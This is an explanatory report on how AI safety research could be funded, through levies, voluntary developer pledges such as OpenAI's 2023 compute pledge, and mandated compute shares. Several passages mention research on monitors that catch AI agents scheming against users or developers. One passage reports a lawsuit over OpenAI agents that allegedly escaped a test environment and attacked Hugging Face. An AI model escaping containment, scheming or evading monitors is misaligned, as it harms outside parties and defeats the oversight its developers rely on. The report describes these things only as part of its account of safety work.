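# Paying for AI safety research: levies, voluntary pledges and mandated contributions

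## Why safety research is underfunded, and three ways to pay for it

AI safety research is meant to reduce or measure the risk that AI systems will cause serious harm. It includes tests of whether a model will help someone build a weapon, methods for reading what happens inside a neural network, and ways of supervising AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human input. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, do both. Universities, non-profits and government institutes also work on safety, mostly with money from philanthropists and taxpayers.

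Economists would normally expect safety research to be underfunded because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, including rival developers and anyone a dangerous system might harm. Governments could impose a compulsory levy in money, or legally require developers to contribute staff time, access or compute (the processing capacity of AI chips). Developers could also make voluntary pledges. Which of these makes sense depends on the size of the shortfall and on what kind of economic good the research is.

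### Public goods and free riding

One person can use a public good, such as street lighting, without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Since people benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to wait for others to pay, which economists call free riding. The good can then go unprovided even when everyone would be better off if they all paid a share.

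Some safety research fits this description closely. When a developer publishes a method for detecting that a model is hiding something from its overseers, every rival can use the method the next day. A shared test is as useful to the tenth developer as to the first, and probably more useful, because the tenth can compare its results with those of the other nine.

Other safety work does not fit this explanation at all, because customers pay for it. A bank buying an AI assistant will pay extra for one that does not leak customer records or obey instructions hidden in an e-mail. The developer can charge a higher price for the safer product, so competition leads it to fund the work itself. Public money spent here would have low additionality, meaning that most of the funded research would have happened anyway.

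Much safety research falls between a purely public good and a purely private one. A developer can keep a finding secret, so that rivals must repeat the work or do without it. Secrecy lets the developer recover some of the finding's commercial value, but the developer still can't charge the public for the accidents the finding helps prevent.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and, once published, saves each of five developers $40 million and the public $400 million. A developer that funded it alone would lose $60 million, so none will. If the five split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million and come out $20 million ahead. The project saves the developers and the public $600 million in total, six times its cost.

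Each developer does better if the others split the bill without it. With four payers, each pays $25 million and still gains $15 million, but the developer that stays out gains the full $40 million. With three payers, the gain per payer falls to just under $7 million. With two, each payer loses $10 million and the deal collapses. Three willing developers would therefore be enough, but all five would like to be among the two that stay out. Five firms that know one another can still bargain, and each can make its promise conditional on the others paying, which is a reason to take voluntary pledges seriously.

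If the cost rose to $300 million and the benefits stayed the same, the developers would lose money even if they all agreed to contribute, because they would pay $300 million to save $200 million. Society as a whole would still get $600 million of benefit for that $300 million. Cooperation within the industry can stop developers from free riding on each other, but it gives them no financial reason to count the $400 million of benefit that goes to the public.

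The problem is worse for real developers than in the example because they are also rivals, and chips and staff used for safety can't be used to compete. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, the Stanford economist Charles Jones described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves all of them worse off. Each lab reasons that the others will carry on even if it slows down, so it may as well keep going. Jones was talking about speed, not research budgets, but the same reasoning applies to any safety measure that makes a developer fall behind its rivals.

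Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed publicly in October 2026 to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will host outside evaluators even if others don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. This is one commentator's reading, but it fits how a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would behave, doing alone what barely weakens its competitive position and making the rest conditional on its rivals doing the same.

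In theory, free riding leads developers to fund too little safety research. They still have reasons to fund some, because they have staff who care about the problem and an accident would damage their own reputation. Theory alone therefore can't establish how large the shortfall is.

### Levy, pledge and contribution in kind

A levy is a compulsory payment in money that a government collects from a defined group for a stated purpose. In the example, the government would take $20 million from each of the five developers and commission the project. No developer could opt out and free ride on the others. But someone outside the companies would have to choose the projects and find people to do them. Jones raises one possible levy, a tax on GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), as an open question.

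A voluntary pledge is a promise of money, compute or staff that no law enforces. It can start quickly because it needs no statute, and a developer can offer whatever it knows to be useful. In the example, each developer promises $20 million. A developer that quietly breaks its promise keeps the $20 million, and it still gets the research if the others cover the gap.

A mandated contribution in kind is a legal duty to supply compute, staff time or access instead of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a proposal of this type from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The proposal would reserve minimum shares of a developer's compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limit the model that the developer may use for research, and set a monthly ceiling on risk. A duty in kind can secure resources that money may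 not buy. Its typical weakness is that the developer can count work it had already planned towards the obligation.

Governments could also fund safety research from general taxation. In the example, two thirds of the benefit goes to the public, so it is fair to argue that the public should pay part of the cost. The argument for charging developers is that their products create the risk.

### What research needs besides money

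Safety research uses money, compute, specialist time, and access to unreleased models and internal records. Money can buy some of the others, but not all, and not always quickly.

Outside researchers, such as university groups with grants, can rent compute, but they compete for it with developers that reserve capacity years ahead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of it conditional.

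Specialist time is even scarcer. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post, estimates that roughly 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. According to the discussion below the post, the non-technical count relies on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and some of these may be too high. A commenter objected that the count included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies with safety teams, which would make it too low. Even at twice this size, the field would be small, and a sudden rise in funding could increase salaries faster than headcount.

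Access to unreleased models has no market price, so even a research group with $100 million cannot study one, or the records of how it behaved in training, unless the developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. This is a pledge of access, and Anthropic chooses its terms.

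A levy provides money, which the recipient must then use to obtain compute, staff time or access. A duty to contribute in kind can provide these directly. A pledge can provide money or any of the other three, in whatever amount the developer chooses.

### How much spending Jones can justify

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending is justified by putting a value on lives. US agencies use about $10 million per statistical life when they set safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones calculates that spending 5–10% of income a year is justified, before accounting for how well the spending works.

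Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was optimal, so the comparison is evidence of what a society will tolerate rather than what it should spend.

His model then adds the missing piece, effectiveness. A single representative person divides income between consumption and mitigation, where mitigation is any spending that lowers the chance of one extinction event at the end of a period of, say, ten years. The person keeps adding to mitigation until the last dollar buys expected future life worth exactly as much as the consumption given up. Rearranged, that condition reads:

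s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation and δ is the extinction risk. The term v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000 gives a v of about 180. Jones first uses values he considers low, η = 0.01 and δ = 1%. The right-hand side is then 0.018, so s is about 1.8% of GDP.

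For the full calculation he has to assume how risk responds to money. In the baseline case the risk is 1% without any mitigation, and unlimited spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal share is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would bring the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

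| Assumption changed from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without mitigation is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without mitigation is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
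| One future generation, equal in size to the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

How much to spend on safety research depends on how effective the spending is. A large budget is hard to justify if the money achieves little, but less money is also needed if it works very well.

None of these cases comes near zero, but Jones also works out when zero would be right. Roughly, mitigation is worth starting only if

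ξ × T × WTP > 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of eliminating the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Make spending five times less effective and the product drops to 0.6, so the best budget is nothing. A starting risk of 0.1% instead of 1% has the same result.

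Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random: a risk of 0 to 2%, a removable share of that risk from 0 to 100%, a life worth $5–15 million, and similarly wide ranges for effectiveness and timing. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in fewer than 2%, so a small programme was almost never optimal. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which it was zero fell to 12.8%.

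The value-of-life step is conventional and hard to dismiss. The simulation percentages are weaker than they look, because they describe how much of a range Jones chose himself favours spending. His values for ξ, in particular, are not based on any measurement. His formula also makes the first dollar the most productive, which would be wrong if early money could not be used until people had been trained. And "mitigation" is broader than research, since the equations do not distinguish a safety laboratory from tighter security or a slower release schedule.

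Other assumptions lower the estimate of how much to spend. The baseline gives no weight to future generations, and because it is calibrated to the United States, it leaves out what other countries would gain. Jones softened his conclusion slightly between versions. In his January 2025 draft, he wrote that even a selfish perspective "implies that we should be spending significant amounts"; in March, he wrote that it "suggests that we might".

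The representative person in the model also stands for a whole society making one decision, with no rivals and nobody to free-ride on. The result therefore estimates what a country should want to spend and does not predict what any developer will choose to spend.

### What anyone spends now

There are only partial counts of actual spending, each in a different unit. The best count in dollars covers philanthropy. The rows in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for most of both totals, with $400 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026.

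Many of the entries are guesses, as the compiler admits in the footnotes. The Coefficient figure for 2025 covers only grants the funder has made public. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the compiler doubled the growth in its reported total over the first half of 2026. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The total also includes training, policy work and other things that are not research, and it leaves out companies and governments.

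The best evidence for companies is Anthropic's data on its computing power. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), in a sample week in July 2026 safety received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally, so a looser definition of safety research would give a higher share. The company also cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026).

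That share gives a crude ceiling in dollars. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $540 million, or $1.1 billion a year. The true figure on Anthropic's own classification should be lower, because the $8.95 billion includes the cost of serving customers and the 6% applies only to research. But the estimate leaves out salaries, and it applies a share from one week in July to the preceding six months.

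Other counts use people or papers. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gives a rough estimate that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* describes a more systematic method, in which a language model reads the titles of developers' publications and estimates the probability that each is about safety. This method covers only what companies choose to publish, so a developer that publishes its safety work and keeps its capability work secret will appear to devote more of its research to safety than it does.

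Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones's mean of 8.1% would be about $2.5 trillion. The $1.8 billion expected from philanthropy in 2026 is around 0.6% of $310 billion. Even if salaries, the other developers and governments brought the worldwide total to $10 billion, a deliberately generous assumption, that would be about 3% of $310 billion.

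Better accounting is unlikely to close a gap of that size. The best argument against higher spending is that the risk is small or that money does little to reduce it, as in the one-third of Jones's simulations where the optimal budget is zero. Jones's estimate is a poor guide to the rate of any levy, since it does not distinguish research from other mitigation and assumes a level of effectiveness that supporters of a levy would have to demonstrate. It does support spending a good deal more than now, provided that the extra money can buy research that works.

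## Voluntary pledges by AI developers

Developers have already promised compute, money and access for safety research, but the track record of these pledges is short, and much of it comes from one company, OpenAI.

A promise of $10 million is easy to check by confirming that the recipient got the money, but a promise of a percentage is harder to check. Someone has to decide what it is a percentage of and over how many years, and someone outside the company has to see the accounts. A developer that falls short mostly risks damage to its reputation, since a public announcement is not normally a contract enforceable in court. Staff may resign, and officials may trust the developer's next promise less.

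### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The team would be led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so the team probably needed chips more than salaries. OpenAI promised that over four years it would give the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

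The words "to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's compute as it acquired more. The announcement did not state how much compute had been secured, and "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. It also did not explain how the 20% would be spread over the four years. A person who later spoke to the press about the team said its members never learned whether they would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

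Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its capacity every year, to 200, 400 and then 800. The table gives the share of each year's compute that the team would get under different readings of the pledge.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 units in every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
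| 5 units in every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Many readers in 2023 probably understood the pledge as the last row describes it. The South China Morning Post, for instance, wrote that OpenAI would give 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which applies the four years to when OpenAI acquires the compute instead of when it uses it. That version is almost four times as large as the most generous reading of what OpenAI wrote, and fifteen times as large as the other two. If capacity tripled every year, even the generous reading would fall to 0.7% of the company's compute by year four.

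The team does not seem to have received the promised amount on any ordinary reading of the pledge. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said its compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and never came near 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. When the researchers asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

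Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win compute for it. Another source said the team had been short from the start. The four-year promise depended on one executive's standing if the first five are right, but never shaped the budget if the sixth is.

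In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the company would fold the team into its broader research. The team had published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's departure by describing a safety programme based more on testing models under development than on theory about future ones.

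Most of this account rests on anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which fits what the anonymous sources said.

Whether OpenAI broke the exact terms of its pledge is harder to settle. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI did not promise all the compute to one team, writing that it expected "many teams to contribute". In 2024 it could therefore have argued that a share of 1–2% was on schedule and that other teams would use most of the compute later. That is a poor excuse for refusing chips to the group that OpenAI had called its chief research bet, but the wording committed the company to little. A law that set a compute share would have to define the base and the period much more precisely.

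The people best placed to check OpenAI's promise also had reason to keep quiet. The company's exit agreements at the time let it take back a former employee's vested equity if that person criticised it publicly. Altman said that he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kahn's sources still asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their equity. Falling short brought OpenAI bad publicity and contributed to the loss of a senior researcher, but this probably hurt the company less than setting aside a fifth of its chips would have.

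### Gifts to outside researchers

Pledges of money have gone better, although the sums are much smaller. The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023. According to *AI Safety Fund*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, it has a little over $10 million from the Forum's founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Based on the figure in the Indian Express, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every five hours in the first half of 2026.

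The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, in December 2025, it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It made these grants about a year after inviting proposals in late 2024. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect biological threats that involve protein mimics, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. It is too early to judge the research by its results.

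Part of the delay may come from a change of management. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed its independence. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Outside researchers now get this money from an association of the companies they might want to criticise. The Forum hasn't necessarily chosen grantees badly, and several of them test the kinds of system that the donors sell. But applicants can see who the donors are, and a researcher who wants a second grant might avoid the most awkward questions without being asked to.

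The Alignment Project avoids some of this by having a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, choose the projects. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from public agencies, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, raising the total to £27 million, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. One grant supports work by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on rules and incentives for controlling AI systems. Another funds a test of a training method whose outcomes may be easier to predict.

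OpenAI's share was £5.6 million, or about a fifth. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could be funded. If so, the grant's additionality was high, at least when it was made. At the average project grant of £450,000, OpenAI's money paid for about 12 projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded.

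The project also shows how fragile this kind of funding is. When the Institute announced the grants in February, it promised to open applications for the next round in the summer. According to a later notice on UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the Institute expects to run other academic grants. Research groups that had planned to apply are left without that round. The notice gives no reason, so it would be unfair to blame the company donors.

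### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made by far the largest pledge of 2026. It owns about a quarter of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion. In March 2026 it said it would give away at least $1 billion within a year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave $7.6 million in grants, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund.

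Only some of the $1 billion is for safety research. The Foundation also supports medical research, community groups and work on how AI affects jobs. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under a programme he leads, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He did not say how the money was divided, but an equal split among the four areas would put about $32 million into model safety, three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Some of the biological work, such as better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, would help in any epidemic but is not research on making AI systems less dangerous.

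The model-safety money is for independent testing, industry standards and basic research. In a job advertisement titled *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the OpenAI Foundation sought the programme's "founding grantmaker", which suggests that it promised the money before it had the staff to spend it.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) pointed out that it gave no time frame. Without an end date, which the 2023 compute pledge had, the commitment is hard to value. Spread over ten years, it would be $2.5 billion a year for both causes combined, and over fifty years it would be $500 million a year.

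OpenAI itself has made smaller commitments. In October 2026 it agreed to work with Poland's NASK research institute on ways to test AI systems and strengthen their safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* gave no sum. In November OpenAI promised $2 million for research on children and AI, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. Much of that money will pay for tools to measure the risks and benefits of AI for young people.

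### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 the pledges shifted to access for outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in whatever its rivals did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

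About two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed the evaluators as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It also gave headings for the rules they will work under, covering a secure on-site environment, a process for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods before publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

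Apollo will look for signs that models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

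This is a valuable contribution in kind, since a grant could not have bought the same access. By mid-November it had produced signed agreements, with reports still to come. Its value will depend on details not given in the headings, such as how long OpenAI can delay a publication and who decides a dispute.

OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), reported that its terms cover internal controls,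 an external auditor and a board committee.

None of those terms commits a company to pay for research. Auditors can usefully check whether a company follows its own controls, but that doesn't produce better controls. Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, so the accord may have added little at OpenAI on this point. The company can count one set of assessments towards both promises. Voluntary pledges therefore also encourage relabelling, which critics usually associate with legal duties.

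The penalty for a misleading promise may be rising. On the day OpenAI named its evaluators, California's attorney general sued the company over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards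 it has strengthened since.

No court has tested these claims. If the state wins, other developers could also face penalties for describing their safety practices falsely. Enforcing a promise about future spending would be harder, because a developer that fell short could say that it meant the promise when it made it and that circumstances changed. The suit might also lead companies to promise less, or more vaguely.

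### Speed, donor control and withdrawal

Pledges take effect faster than laws. The AI Safety Fund started its first round of grants about six months after its launch, the Alignment Project announced its first grants after seven months, and OpenAI signed agreements for embedded evaluators about nine weeks after promising them. Pledges can also cross borders, while a government can compel only companies within its jurisdiction. The Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries.

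Developers also know things that legislators don't. In its announcement of the Alignment Project grant, OpenAI argues that companies like it are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders are better at conceptual and exploratory research that doesn't fit any company's plans. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, since it keeps the expensive research in-house, but it is also fairly convincing. An official who wrote a list of required research in 2023 would probably have missed some of what METR and Apollo are about to study.

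Competition is the main reason to doubt pledges. The promises that developers have kept cost them little. OpenAI's £5.6 million could not have delayed a product, but a fifth of its 2023 compute could have, and OpenAI reportedly fell short on that pledge. A few cases from a small industry can't prove a rule, but the pattern is what we would expect if developers were free riding. Success with small pledges is therefore weak evidence that large ones would work.

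Donors also choose what to fund and who the evaluators are. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so a finding that damaged the company would also shrink the Foundation's budget. Placing a public body between donors and researchers, as in the Alignment Project, reduces this problem but does not remove it. The UK AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to its recruits, and it may hesitate to offend the companies that provide those models.

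Finally, a donor can stop giving. OpenAI reassigned a team in the first year of a four-year promise. Researchers who train students or build laboratories need money for longer than that, and uncertain funding may attract only projects that are easy to abandon. Britain's gambling industry had similar trouble with voluntary funding, which a statutory levy eventually replaced.

### Conditional pledges

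A developer that fears being the only one to pay can promise to pay if its rivals do. In the earlier example, a $100 million project would save each of five developers $40 million. Each signs a promise to pay $20 million if the other four do the same. If anyone refuses, nobody pays. Signing is safe because it costs nothing if the deal fails and gains the developer $20 million if it succeeds. A developer that refuses can no longer save $40 million at the others' expense, because the project does not go ahead.

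The other four may not stick to this condition, however. If one developer refuses, they would be tempted to go ahead anyway, because they could pay $25 million each and still come out $15 million better off. A developer that expects this will hold out and collect its $40 million. So the condition has to bind the developers that set it, which a press release doesn't do. A contract might, or the developers could pay into an account that automatically returns the money if any of the five payments is missing.

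Requiring only three signatures protects the project from one or two refusals, but it brings back free riding. A developer that expects exactly two others to sign would gain just under $7 million by joining, while one that expects three others to sign would gain $15 million by joining and $40 million by staying out. The better threshold therefore depends on whether the organisers are more worried about a company that would never pay or about companies that would pay only if they had to.

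Compute is harder to handle this way than money. Developers cannot put a year's worth of chips in an account in case a rival defaults, and each would have to trust the others' figures every quarter. They would also need a common definition of safety research. Without one, a rival with a looser definition than Anthropic's could meet its share by relabelling other work as safety research, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether its own pledge still held. One developer's shortfall, or even a rumour of one, could release all the others from their pledges.

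The strength of a conditional pledge also depends on who counts as a rival. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a promise to slow down only if the whole industry does. A condition that broad is easy to accept because a single company in another country could keep it from ever being met. Naming only four or five companies would make the promise more likely to take effect, but would leave each of them exposed to a competitor that hadn't signed.

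Conditional pledges also give developers no reason to count the benefit to the public. In the $300 million version of the project, each of the five would pay $60 million to save $40 million, even if all of them signed. Governments could make the project worthwhile for developers with a conditional offer of their own. If the public paid $150 million once all five had signed, each developer would pay $30 million and gain a net $10 million. Any public contribution above $100 million would leave the developers better off, and in this example the public would still get $400 million of benefit.

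## Requiring developers to contribute compute, staff time and access

If competition stops developers from keeping expensive promises, a government can require them all to contribute at the same time. A legal duty must be worded far more precisely than a press release, because companies that don't want to comply will look for gaps. Existing proposals vary widely in how much of that precise wording they include.

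### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and 22 others, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

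The money would cover many kinds of research. Some of it aims to make AI systems reliable, for example by overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers, or by understanding how a model reaches a decision. Other work would help governments and the public, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The money could also go towards reducing bias and making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, which customers already pay for to some extent. A company could probably get a long way towards a third without doing much about the risk of losing control of an AI system.

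The call also leaves the budget undefined. A developer's research spending covers both salaries and compute, and a third of one is not interchangeable with a third of the other. It is also unclear whether a large technology company should count all its AI research, including work on advertising or search, or only its work on frontier models. Bengio and his co-authors describe the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but that depends on how the rest of the budget is spent. If a developer spends $9 billion on research, a third is $3 billion. If the other $6 billion all goes to capabilities, safety gets half as much as capabilities. The two amounts are equal only if $3 billion of the remainder goes to research on neither safety nor capabilities.

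These gaps are forgivable in a short consensus paper meant to persuade companies to change their priorities. But if a legislature copied the sentence into law, each company could decide for itself how to define the budget, what period to measure and which research counts.

### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, is much more specific. Its main purpose is to slow AI development, and the safety requirement gives developers a useful purpose for some of the compute they can no longer spend on capability research. The group wrote it in about a week and calls its proposals tentative.

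The safety requirement would start low, at about 5% of a developer's compute. The developer could use this compute for its own safety research or donate it to AI safety non-profits. By default, it would have to publish the results and code from everything it ran on this compute, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and would have instructions to make sure that any capability progress was published.

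The government would adjust these rules until the compute was producing safety research without too much capability research, then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. A separate rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for serving outside customers. Developers would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data or their own records of serving customers. Otherwise a friendly customer could use the reserved compute to generate training data and send it back to the developer.

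Under the starting shares that Gan assumes in his model, a developer with 100,000 identical chips would use 45% of them for customers, 5% for safety research and 50% for capability research.

| Rule | Customers | Safety research | Capability research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| A third of research compute for safety | 45,000 | 18,300 | 36,700 |
| 5% minimum for safety | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
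| 25% minimum for safety, 70% for customers | 70,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

The second row applies the call for a third to compute alone, which is only one way to read it.

With the 5% minimum, this developer would only have to publish its safety research, not shift any compute to it. Real developers may be in a similar position. Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, and Gan infers from the company's share filing that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of that year. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute was therefore below 6% and probably nearer 4%. A 5% minimum would add little research at that company, though it could make more of the existing research public.

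In the final stage, however, capability research would lose 90% of its chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capability as much as an extra 5% of compute would, so capability research would effectively drop from 50,000 chips to 10,000. If the pace of research varies with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it would fall by about 55%. Safety would have five times as many chips as capability research, a far bigger shift than Bengio and his co-authors called for.

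At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of 25,000 chips is worth about $440 million. One developer would then be contributing about 80% of the roughly $550 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

The group would introduce the full version once companies reach Automated Coder, its term for the point when they would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, it recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of 5–20%, mainly because nobody has worked out the details of the publication rules.

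### Counting chips and customers

Setting the minimum as a percentage of current compute avoids one weakness of OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which covered only the compute the company had secured by then. If the developer in the example grew to 200,000 chips, a 25% minimum would rise to 50,000.

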